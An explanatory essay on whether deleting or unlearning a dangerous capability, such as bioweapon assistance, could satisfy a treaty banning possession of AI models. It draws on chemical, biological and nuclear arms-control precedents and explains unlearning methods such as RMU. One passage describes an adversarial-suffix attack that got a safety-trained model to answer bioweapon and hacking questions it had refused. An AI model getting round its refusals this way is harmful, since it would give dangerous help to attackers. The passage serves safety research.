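# Removing a dangerous capability from an AI model as a way to comply with a possession ban

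## What would it mean to keep a banned AI model but remove what makes it dangerous?

When states agree to give up a kind of weapon, they also have to agree on what to do with the weapons they already have. They usually destroy them, but some treaties have also allowed conversion, in which the owner alters a weapon or a weapons plant for permitted use. The same choice would arise if governments banned artificial intelligence (AI) models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A company or state that held such a model could delete it, or keep it and try to remove the dangerous capability by further training. Whether a treaty could accept the second option depends on what the further training does to the model, and on properties of software that weapons factories don't share.

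### Weights and training

These models are neural networks, large sets of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, software runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Everything the model can do is therefore encoded in the weights, not in instructions that a programmer wrote. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on suitable computers.

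Pre-training, the first stage, exposes the network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning, which comes later, is further training of the finished network on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it better at reading X-rays. It can be very cheap. According to the same report, fine-tuning one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on the outputs of a larger model reportedly cost about $10,000. The difference in cost matters because a holder who wants to change a model without building a new one uses fine-tuning or something close to it, and so does anyone who wants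 to change the model back.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its release is irreversible, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but cannot delete the copies that users have stored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may therefore appear soon afterwards in an open-weight model.

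### Capability and behaviour

A capability is something a system can do, together with how well it can do it under given conditions. A behaviour is what the system does when someone gives it a request. In safety fine-tuning, the most common safeguard in current models, developers teach a model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help in growing a pathogen. The refusal is a behaviour, and it is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a model that refuses may still be able to help.

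*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Safety training teaches the model when to use a capability but leaves that capability at least partly in place. Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge or abilities so that the model behaves as if it had never learned them, though the paper warns that many unlearning methods only mask what they are supposed to remove.

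People who test models for danger already work with this distinction. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed to testing versions of a model without safety training, because that training could hide what the model is able to do. The company told its testers to assume that users might trick a model out of its refusals and that thieves might steal the weights. For open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets a stricter measure, which counts any capability a well-resourced outsider could draw out of the weights by fine-tuning, however the model behaves at release.

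*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a capability as fully removed when restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Effort is easier to test than whether any trace of the capability remains inside the network. The paper adds that partial removal is still useful, particularly for closed models, because it makes misuse harder for customers who have no access to the weights. That reasoning does not apply to a treaty, because the party under suspicion is the holder, who has the weights and can fine-tune them at will.

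### Why a ban on possession raises the question

A possession ban forbids having a thing at all, while a use ban forbids only using it. For example, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep stocks of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibited the stocks as well.

Under a ban on use, the holder of a dangerous AI model can comply fairly simply by keeping the model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for abuse and helping nobody make a weapon, because the rule covers only behaviour. Under a possession ban, holding the model file is itself a violation, even if nobody ever runs it, so training the model to refuse is no defence. The holder must either get rid of the file or turn it into something the ban does not cover. Only the second option requires anyone to decide whether the altered model is still the banned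 one.

Armed forces have long made a similar decision about military equipment. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Demilitarization Program* (2022) defines demilitarization as "eliminating the functional capabilities and inherent military design features" of equipment. The methods range from removing and destroying critical features to cutting up, crushing or melting the whole item, and the definition requires certification and verification. The department wants to prevent anyone from using the item for its intended purpose or learning its design from the remains.

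So official rules already accept the idea of disabling a thing by removing only its critical features, at least for hardware. The case of a model differs in two ways. First, the American rule mainly concerns property that is about to leave the department's control, whereas the holder of a model wants to keep using it. Second, an armourer can take the critical part out of a gun, but nobody can do that with a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that researchers can sometimes find features of the weights that are associated with certain inputs or outputs, but that the deeper workings remain effectively opaque to them. Anyone removing a capability therefore has to work largely by training and testing, without seeing the part they are trying to remove.

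No treaty banning the possession of AI models is in force, and none appears to be close. Talks on a related subject, weapons that select and attack targets without human control, have not produced binding rules in well over a decade. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a growing number of proposals for AI agreements. One draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would mainly limit the computing power that goes into a model worldwide, but its general obligations would also have states prohibit possession of dangerous systems. In September 2025, more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international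 "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Their statement did not specify what the lines should be, as the news site Transformer noted in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

Few authors have discussed removal as a way of complying with such a ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for states to check one another's compliance with three policy goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are authentic. The third would matter for an altered model too, since inspectors would need to know that they were testing the right model.

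### One model and what its holder could do

Suppose that a company has trained a general-purpose model and keeps it closed. Doctors use it to take notes and search the medical literature, and programmers use it to write and correct code. New tests then show that it gives enough help with a biological weapon to meet the threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy: it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The case is plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that these would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Now suppose that a possession ban using Anthropic's threshold takes effect.

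The company can delete the model. Under an earlier version of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic would delete the weights of a model above the threshold if it could not protect them even with interim measures. It expected to do this rarely, if ever. For a leading model, deletion writes off an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. The doctors and programmers lose their tool or fall back on a weaker one. Programmers at least would notice the difference, since some studies find that developers finish certain tasks 20 to 30% faster with AI assistants. To build a successor, the company would have to repeat pre-training, and unless it changes what goes into the new model, that model may well end up over the same threshold.

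The company could move the weights to an isolated network and let nobody use them, but this would not comply with the ban because the company would still possess the model. It would also have to keep paying for security while the model earned nothing. Anthropic estimated that its own security standard for such models would occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, and even that standard did not aim to stop a sophisticated insider or a state programme that singled out the company. Storage might serve as a temporary measure while the company prepares another way to comply, if the treaty allows the time.

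The remaining option is to remove the dangerous capability. The main drawback for the company is a loss of quality, and an early experiment gives some idea of how large that loss is. In March 2024 TIME reported on work by the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, whose researchers had written a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, then tried to make two open-weight models unlearn part of that knowledge. The larger model, Yi-34B-Chat, answered 76% of the biology questions correctly before the unlearning and 31% afterward, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 73% to 69%, which seems a modest loss.

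The average conceals significant drops in performance on virology and computer security, which are serious losses for a model that doctors and programmers pay to use. The researchers did not try to remove dangerous chemistry, partly because they judged it too tightly bound up with ordinary chemistry. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes this difficulty as general, because knowledge in a model is so entangled that the side effects of unlearning are hard to predict. It adds that a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. Altering the model need not cost much compared with pre-training, but testing adds to the bill (the two organisations paid experts $200,000 for their time on the 4,157 questions). Even then, a low score may not show whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach.

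### The original file

Removing a capability from a model differs from converting a weapons plant because it ordinarily produces a second file. When a state converts a chemical weapons plant to make medicines, there is still only one plant. With a model, software reads the weights, computes changed ones and saves the result. The original remains, with its full capability, until somebody deletes it, and so do any backups, copies on other machines and snapshots from earlier in training. When the engineers finish, the company in the example has two models, one of which is still illegal. The engineers may even have a good reason to keep the original for a while, since running the two side by side is the obvious way to find out what else the change has damaged.

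Under a possession ban, a company therefore has to delete the original model even if it removes the dangerous capability. Removal lets it keep a working, though weaker, model after the original is gone. Other states would need to confirm both that the altered model lacks the capability and that the company has kept no copy of the original.

If the model had been open-weight, altering the company's own copy would solve very little, because everyone who had downloaded the weights would have a copy too. The company could publish the altered version and ask them to switch, but it could not make them, and it would have no list of who they were.

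## What have weapons treaties accepted as elimination?

When an owner alters a bomb or a factory, no unaltered copy remains, but states have found it hard to agree how much must change before a weapon no longer counts as one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, addresses this question in great detail and sets one standard for the weapons and another for the plants that made them.

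### Destroying the weapons

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, whose official text is published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, requires each member state to destroy the chemical weapons it has. It defines destruction as a process that converts the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons, and that makes shells and other devices irreversibly unusable. States choose their own methods, but they may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

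The treaty does not explain the word "essentially". John Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985 to 2020, writes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024) that a chemist would take the phrase to mean breaking the bonds in the toxic molecules, for instance by incineration. The elements remain after this, so a determined state could in principle recover the arsenic from the waste of lewisite, a blister agent, and use it to make a new stock. But recovering it would be more trouble than starting afresh, and Walker thinks this is probably what the negotiators meant by "essentially".

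On this reading, destruction must leave the former owner with no head start over someone who begins with ordinary raw materials, but it does not have to make a return to weapons impossible. Google DeepMind's effort-based definition of a fully removed capability is based on the same idea.

Shells and bombs are simpler to deal with than the chemicals inside them. After draining the chemical, workers can crush a shell's casing or cut a bomb in half. Walker regards sending the scrap for recycling as irreversible, but adds that a foundry could cast the same metal into new munitions. The treaty therefore also needs provisions such as short-notice inspections wherever other states suspect a violation.

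A state that has destroyed its entire stockpile could still build another, since civilian industry uses many of the same ingredients. The Convention therefore combines destruction with lasting checks on that industry. OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections for 2024, of which 200 took place at industrial sites and 29 concerned chemical weapons directly.

Eight states declared about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons. All of it has been destroyed except about three tonnes, which went to permitted uses. The treaty allowed ten years for destruction, or fifteen with an extension. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, about eleven years after the extended deadline.

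These figures cover only the weapons that states declared, so they don't show whether a state kept others. OPCW inspectors confirmed that Syria's declared weapons were destroyed, but from 2014 on they also spent years trying to resolve gaps in its declaration. In 2026, after a change of government, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights. Newsday reported that one reason was the new government's willingness to destroy stocks of toxic munitions that Syria had previously hidden.

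The Convention has looser rules for weapons made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too much to be used. An ammunition expert can often recognise such a shell by its rusted casing. But according to Walker, the commission that prepared the treaty's entry into force could not agree on criteria for usability, so inspectors had to use criteria from a few member states. He concludes that negotiators should expect difficulty even with terms that specialists find straightforward.

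### Converting the plants

The Convention also generally requires states to destroy production plants, but a state may ask to convert a plant to permitted use in "exceptional cases of compelling need". The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, must recommend the request, and the conference of all members must approve it. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* states that both approvals are required because conversion is a "significant departure" from the principle of destroying every such plant.

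States used the exception quite often. Fourteen states declared a total of 97 plants, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23. The converted plants belonged to five states, according to the United Nations.

Article V(14) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a converted plant to be "not more capable of being reconverted into a chemical weapons production facility" than any other plant in peaceful use that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 1, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses.

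Inspectors judge the converted plant against an ordinary peaceful one. A pharmaceutical factory has reaction vessels, pumps and chemists, and with enough time and new equipment its owner might use it to make weapons. The Convention accepts that possibility in thousands of ordinary factories, so it also accepts it in a converted one, provided that the plant's past gives the owner no advantage. According to the US analysis, the comparison leaves out plants used for protective, military or law-enforcement purposes, even though the Convention permits those purposes. This makes the standard stricter, because a plant already equipped for military work with dangerous chemicals could be closer to weapons production than a fertiliser factory.

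It is hard to check directly how quickly a plant could return to making nerve agent, because a test would mean restarting production. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex therefore adds physical conditions. Part V, which the OPCW publishes as *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, requires the owner to destroy all specialised equipment at the plant and eliminate every special feature that distinguishes the buildings from those in normal peaceful use. Inspectors can check these items against an inventory.

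The annex also bars the plant, once converted, from producing, processing or consuming any chemical on Schedule 1 or on the next list, Schedule 2. The plant may not make other highly toxic chemicals unless the Executive Council decides that this would pose no risk to the treaty's purpose. Ordinary factories may work with Schedule 2 chemicals if they accept declarations and inspections, so an owner who keeps a plant by converting it accepts restrictions that competitors do not have.

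Inspectors and other member states are involved from the beginning. A state applying to convert a plant must explain how its plan would prevent a "standby" capacity to make weapons. Inspectors visit within 90 days. If another member state objects to the request, the states concerned may negotiate for up to 90 more days. Before work starts, the applicant must supply drawings of the plant before and after conversion and an inventory of everything it will destroy or modify. Inspectors then visit the site to confirm the conversion.

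For ten years after the OPCW certifies the conversion, its inspectors have unimpeded access to the plant at any time. They may inspect every area and item of equipment, and take samples anywhere to check for forbidden chemicals and their breakdown products. The owner must also report each year on the plant's activities. After the ten years, the Executive Council decides "the nature of continued verification measures".

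This last phrase led to a dispute. Walker finds the wording clear enough, since it implies that some checking, perhaps less rigorous, would continue. But Russia objected to any further measures, while other Council members wanted modest ones. In 2012 they compromised, agreeing that each plant would receive at least one more inspection after the ten years, followed by five years of monitoring.

The British plants show how such a regime can end. Three former weapons sites, at Nancekuke, Randle and Rhydymwyn, had stopped producing and storing chemical weapons by the early 1950s. Before the compromise, the UK government had concluded that it no longer needed to report on Nancekuke because ten years had passed since its conversion, but after 2012 the annual declarations again included it with the other two. According to the *Annual Report for 2017 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*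 (2018), from the British business department (BEIS), monitoring of Nancekuke and Randle ended in 2017, and Rhydymwyn was to follow in 2018. Inspectors made eight visits to former production plants in Britain in 1997 and none in the last three years the report covers.

Walker thinks a treaty cannot specify which checks it will need more than a decade later. It can only give a governing body the power to decide at that time, and he regards the Convention as a useful precedent for this. The Russian objection also shows the weakness of this approach, since some members may no longer see any danger when the decision is due, and those who still do must persuade them again.

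The Convention has a different rule for plants that states converted temporarily to destroy chemical weapons. Reactivating one of these plants must take at least as long as reactivating a weapons plant that its owner has closed and is only maintaining. To close a plant, workers disconnect the production equipment, block the pipes with metal plates and cut the road and rail links for heavy transport.

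A rule based on time is useful because engineers can estimate how long each step of a restart would take. But this standard is lenient because it uses a closed weapons plant as the comparison, and a closed plant is still a weapons plant. The Convention accepted the standard only as an interim measure. The owner had to destroy the plant as soon as the destruction work was over, and no later than ten years after the treaty entered into force.

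### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, accepts conversion as equal to destruction. Article II obliges each member "to destroy, or to divert to peaceful purposes" its biological agents, weapons and equipment within nine months. The article does not list features that must be eliminated or give a standard to compare converted items against, and the treaty created no inspection body.

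The biological treaty was so permissive because biological agents and equipment can have peaceful uses. It bans agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, according to the US analysis of the chemical treaty. Making a vaccine may require a small culture of a dangerous bacterium, and the same fermentation tank can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. Putting such things to peaceful use can therefore be a real form of compliance. The United States had already done this after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Part of its biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland became a cancer research centre, and its production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas became a toxicology centre.

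The Soviet Union exploited the same ambiguity. It signed the treaty, then expanded its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially did civilian biotechnology. Foreign governments had suspicions but no right to inspect the sites, and they could learn almost nothing from a factory's civilian label about what the factory could do or was doing. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

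The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, has stricter written requirements. Article 4 requires a nuclear-armed state that joins to destroy its weapons under a binding timetable and to carry out the "elimination or irreversible conversion" of all its nuclear-weapons-related facilities. An international authority would verify the result. The state would also have to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons.

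The treaty does not define "irreversible". A literal standard would be hard to meet, because a country that has built a bomb keeps much of the knowledge. Walker uses a provisional definition from nuclear disarmament research, in which irreversibility means limiting the capacity to rearm. Under this definition, irreversibility is a matter of degree. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so nobody has yet had to decide which converted facilities would qualify.

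### Bombers and submarines under New START

States have argued about real conversions. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, required each side to have no more than 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers by 5 February 2018. Each side could destroy its surplus or convert it so that it could no longer carry out its nuclear role. The treaty largely let the owner choose the conversion method and gave the other side the right to inspect the result.

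The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons and disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, 56 in all. On the day of the deadline, it declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. The Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that the converted bombers and disabled tubes were incapable of nuclear use. It also objected that the United States had stopped counting four missile silos because it classed them as training silos. If Russia was right about all 101 items, the American total should have been 901.

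The Russian government made a serious argument that American technicians could undo the changes to bombers and submarines. A converted B-52 looks much like one that can still carry nuclear weapons, and a disabled launch tube remains in the hull of a submarine that carries missiles in its other 20 tubes. A country that plans its forces around the other side's numbers has reason to count a launcher that might return to service in a crisis.

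The United States answered that the conversions met the treaty's terms and that Russia had been able to examine them. The treaty did not require every surplus item to be physically destroyed. Cutting four tubes out of a submarine would have meant rebuilding a vessel that the treaty allowed the United States to keep. Russia objected to what the United States could do in future, and cited no case of a converted launcher returning to nuclear service.

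The two governments never settled the matter. Russia raised it again in February 2023, when it suspended its participation in the treaty, although its main reasons concerned the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Diluted plutonium

The two governments also quarrelled over material from dismantled warheads. Under an agreement signed in 2000 and amended in 2010, each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. The amended version required both to make the plutonium into reactor fuel and irradiate it. Irradiation changes the mix of plutonium isotopes (variants of the element with different atomic weights) and makes the material less attractive for weapons. It also leaves the plutonium inside intensely radioactive spent fuel, from which only a special reprocessing plant can extract it.

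The United States began building a fuel factory in South Carolina, but the estimated cost rose from about $5 billion to about $17 billion. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed abandoning the factory and instead mixing the plutonium with an inert material and burying it about 650 metres underground in a salt formation in New Mexico. President Putin objected that this would preserve a "return potential", because the United States could dig up the material, purify it and make weapons from it again. He suspended the agreement in October 2016, and Russia withdrew from it in October 2025.

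Putin was largely right about the physics. Dilution leaves the isotopes as they were, so anyone who separated the plutonium from the mixture would again have weapon-grade material. The American case was practical. Recovering tonnes of plutonium from a deep repository would be slow, expensive and hard to hide, and burial was far cheaper than finishing the factory. The agreement allowed other methods only if both sides consented in writing, and Russia did not. Russia also attached unrelated demands to its suspension, including an end to sanctions, so the plutonium was probably not its only concern.

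In 1994, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested judging such plans by a "spent fuel standard", under which surplus weapons plutonium should become roughly as hard to use in weapons as the plutonium in ordinary civilian spent fuel, of which the world already had much more. This standard has the same form as Article V(14), with civilian spent fuel as the comparator. Irradiated plutonium meets it almost by definition. Whether diluted and buried plutonium meets it depends on how much weight one gives burial, which a state can reverse by digging, compared with changes in the material itself.

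### Disabling Yongbyon

At Yongbyon, North Korea had a small reactor that produced plutonium, a plant for extracting the plutonium from spent fuel, and a plant for making new fuel. In October 2007, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, it agreed to disable all three by the end of the year. In return, it would receive fuel oil and other aid, and the United States would move towards taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

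Disablement was a compromise between a shutdown, which North Korea could reverse quickly, and dismantlement, which it had not yet agreed to. American officials aimed for measures that would take about a year to undo. Technicians removed equipment and began taking the fuel rods out of the reactor while American experts and IAEA inspectors watched. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

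The arrangement broke down over verification. Before completing its side, the United States wanted an agreed plan for checking North Korea's account of its nuclear programme, including the right to take samples. North Korea replied that this went beyond what it had accepted at that stage, and complained that the promised aid was arriving late. It stopped the disablement work in August 2008 and resumed it in October, after the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it would restore the plants.

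By November 2009, North Korea said it had finished extracting plutonium from the 8,000 fuel rods. Signs that the reactor was operating again appeared in 2013. The most dramatic act of destruction had been the demolition of the cooling tower, but the operators were now using a new cooling system in its place.

Supporters of disablement could say that it halted production for a time and that North Korea would have agreed to nothing more drastic in 2007. A year's delay is also useful if other states use it to respond. But the delay gives warning only while someone is monitoring the plants, and North Korea could end the monitoring in a few days. It also still had the spent fuel and the engineers who knew the plants.

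### Reactivated firearms

Firearms law covers much smaller weapons than these treaties do, but it has far more experience with disabled weapons being made to work again. Collectors, museums and film companies want guns that look real but cannot fire. In 2008 the European Union (EU) told its member states to have an authority check that deactivated guns were irreversibly inoperable, but technical standards still differed between countries. A criminal could buy a deactivated gun in a country with a weak standard and repair it in another.

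The attacks in Paris in January 2015 drew attention to a related gap in the rules on deactivating guns. The gunman who took hostages in a kosher supermarket had rifles that a Slovak dealer had sold legally after they were converted to fire only blanks. Someone had then converted them back to fire live ammunition. The rules did not cover the blank-firing rifles because they could still fire blanks and so were not formally "deactivated".

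In December 2015 the European Commission adopted common technical standards for deactivating firearms in Regulation 2015/2403, which applied from April 2016. The standards specify what a gunsmith must cut, drill or weld on each part. A national authority must then examine the gun, mark it and issue a certificate. A 2017 directive added a legal definition of a deactivated firearm, which requires that all essential components be permanently inoperable and impossible to remove, replace or modify in a way that would reactivate the gun. The directive also closed a gap in the rules by keeping firearms converted to fire blanks in their original legal category.

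Collectors and museums objected that welding and cutting ruin historic objects, and that owners who had followed earlier national standards in good faith could no longer sell their guns without further work. The Commission revised the technical details in 2018, after national authorities reported difficulties applying them, but kept the principle that every essential part must be disabled. Police had seen too many criminals replace the one part that an older standard had required owners to disable.

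### The four treaty tests

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for converted plants contain four requirements. These can be used to test any claim that an owner has converted a weapon rather than just put it aside. The other treaties and disputes show why each requirement is needed.

Rearming from a converted item must be no easier than rearming from something states already accept in peaceful use. This test comes directly from Article V(14) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Walker's reading of "essentially irreversible" and the spent fuel standard both support it. For an AI model, negotiators would have to find an equivalent comparison. The rule for temporarily converted plants used a weaker test, comparing them with a closed weapons plant, as did the disablement of Yongbyon, which aimed for a delay of about a year. Both were meant as steps toward something more permanent.

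The special features must be gone, because the annex requires the owner to destroy specialised equipment and eliminate the distinguishing features of buildings. Long experience behind the EU's firearms rules supports this requirement, since criminals had to replace only one part when only one component had been disabled. The dispute over plutonium concerned the same issue, because burial made the material harder to reach but didn't change its mix of isotopes, which was its most dangerous property.

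An outside party must confirm the conversion. OPCW inspectors check the plant against an inventory, and under the EU rules a national authority must certify each gun. Russia's complaint about the American bombers and submarines shows that even a properly done conversion can fail this test if the other side isn't convinced. The Soviet biological programme shows the danger of having no such test. Confirming what a state has declared also does not guarantee that the declaration is complete, as Syria's hidden munitions showed.

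Inspection must continue afterwards. The Convention gives inspectors ten years of unimpeded access, and the 2012 decision added further checks even for plants that had made no chemical weapons for half a century. Yongbyon is the clearest example of the risk, because inspectors left when other governments most needed to know what was happening there. Continued inspection cannot prevent a state from rearming, but it can give other states time to react. They have more time if the conversion takes more work to reverse.

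## How is a capability removed from a trained model?

Engineers have to remove a capability from a trained model by training it further, and then test what the model can still do. Inspectors at a converted chemical plant can check its special features against an inventory, but nobody can draw up such a list for a neural network's weights. Machine unlearning, the field that studies such removal, grew out of a narrower problem in privacy law.

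### Deleting a person's data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a European Union law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, with some exceptions. A company can easily delete a record from a database, but if it has also trained a model on that record, the record has already influenced the model's weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often read Article 17 as covering the model too, although this reading is still disputed. Destroying a whole model because one person objected would be extreme, and retraining it after every request would cost too much, so researchers looked for a cheaper procedure with the same result as retraining.

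"The same result" has an exact definition. Call the training procedure A, the full training data D, and the part that must go F. Training on everything gives the model A(D), and retraining from scratch without the unwanted part gives A(D − F). An unlearning procedure U starts from the finished model and changes it. The unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), D, F) has the same probability distribution as A(D − F).

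The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. For instance, the software usually reads the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can give different weights, and there is no single correct retrained model to compare against. Exact unlearning requires every possible set of final weights to be as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Someone who examined the resulting model could then learn no more about the deleted data than they could from a retrained model.

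Retraining from scratch meets this definition automatically, but for a leading model it means paying for pre-training again. Engineers can reduce the cost if they plan for deletion in advance. They can divide the training data into portions, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers, so that they only have to retrain one model to meet a deletion request. This doesn't help the holder of a model that wasn't built this way. Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of a model that can't be adapted to such methods after training, and add that the methods are very expensive at the scale of current language models.

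Approximate unlearning relaxes the definition. In a common version, the two distributions only have to be close, so that for any set S of possible models

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

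The company saves the cost of retraining but gets only a probabilistic guarantee. Even that is rarely available for a large language model, because the proofs depend on mathematical assumptions that such models rarely meet. Researchers developed nearly all of the provable methods for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and Bogen and colleagues warn that these methods don't directly apply to models that generate text. In most of what people now call unlearning in language models, engineers alter the weights and report how the model scores on test questions, without offering a proof.

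### Training a model to refuse

In practice, engineers use forms of fine-tuning, all of which work by reducing a number called the loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.05 if that probability was 95%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this for many batches of text.

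In safety fine-tuning, developers collect dangerous requests and pair each one with a refusal. They normally add harmless requests paired with useful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Training on these examples makes the refusals more likely. Many developers also have people or another model compare pairs of answers, then train the model further to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

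This procedure can work without removing any knowledge from the model. The training loss depends only on the words of the reply, and a small change in how the model responds to dangerous-looking requests is enough to reduce it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked Yi-34B-Chat, an open-weight model that had been through ordinary safety training, one question about biological weapons and one about hacking. It refused both. They then used an attack program that adds a string of nonsense text to the request and adjusts the string step by step to make an answer more likely. Within 50 steps, the model answered both questions. The attack didn't change the weights, so the model must already have had the knowledge when it refused.

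### Raising the loss on chosen text

A more direct approach is to run training backwards on the unwanted material. Engineers assemble a forget set, which contains text about what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains text about what it should keep. They then minimise

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain.

Here L_forget is the model's average loss on the forget set, and L_retain is its average loss on the retain set. The minus sign reverses the usual direction of training, so the software changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. The number α (alpha) sets how strongly the procedure protects everything else. Without the retain term, the method is called gradient ascent and tends to damage unrelated abilities, because the same weights serve many purposes.

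The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it after the model has stopped giving the right answer. When the probability of a correct token falls from 1% to 0.01%, for example, the loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2. Continued training may distort the weights until the model can no longer write sensible text. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* lists this "catastrophic collapse" as one of the method's main limitations and describes several partial remedies. Engineers can penalise differences between the altered model's predictions on the retain set and those of the original model. They can also restrict the changes to the parts of the network that seem most closely related to the unwanted material.

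### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues' method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), interferes with the model's internal processing instead of its final predictions. A language model consists of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, and passes the list to the next layer. The later layers use these numbers to interpret the text and predict what follows. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for all other text.

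The loss has two parts. The first applies to the forget set:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set.

In this formula, h(t) is the list of activations that the model being altered produces for token t at one chosen layer. The symbol u is a list with the same number of entries, which the software draws at random before training, scales so that its squared entries add up to one, and then keeps fixed. The number c sets the size of the target activations. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Reducing this loss pulls the activations for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless target.

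The second part applies to the retain set:

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set.

Here h₀(t) is the list of activations that an untouched copy of the original model produces for the same token. Reducing this loss keeps the altered model's processing of ordinary text close to what it was before. The full loss is

L = L_forget + α × L_retain,

where α again balances forgetting against preservation. For Yi-34B, the researchers set c to 300 and α to 350, and applied the loss at layer 15. They changed weights only in that layer and the two before it, and found that a few hundred rounds of training were enough.

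The biology forget set consisted of scientific papers from which experts had written the test questions. The computer security forget set consisted of documents from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The retain set was a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but the method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common, because otherwise the retain term tended to restore what the forget term was meant to remove.

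The random target works because it is large. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, was meant to push the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. The researchers later found that the direction made no difference and that CUT had worked by making the activations larger. Their explanation is that later layers process such large values poorly.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features they represent, even where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap, and proposes a more selective successor. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU's changes are also impossible to interpret because they are just more changes to weights, which means an engineer who has applied RMU can't identify what it removed.

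### The 2024 results

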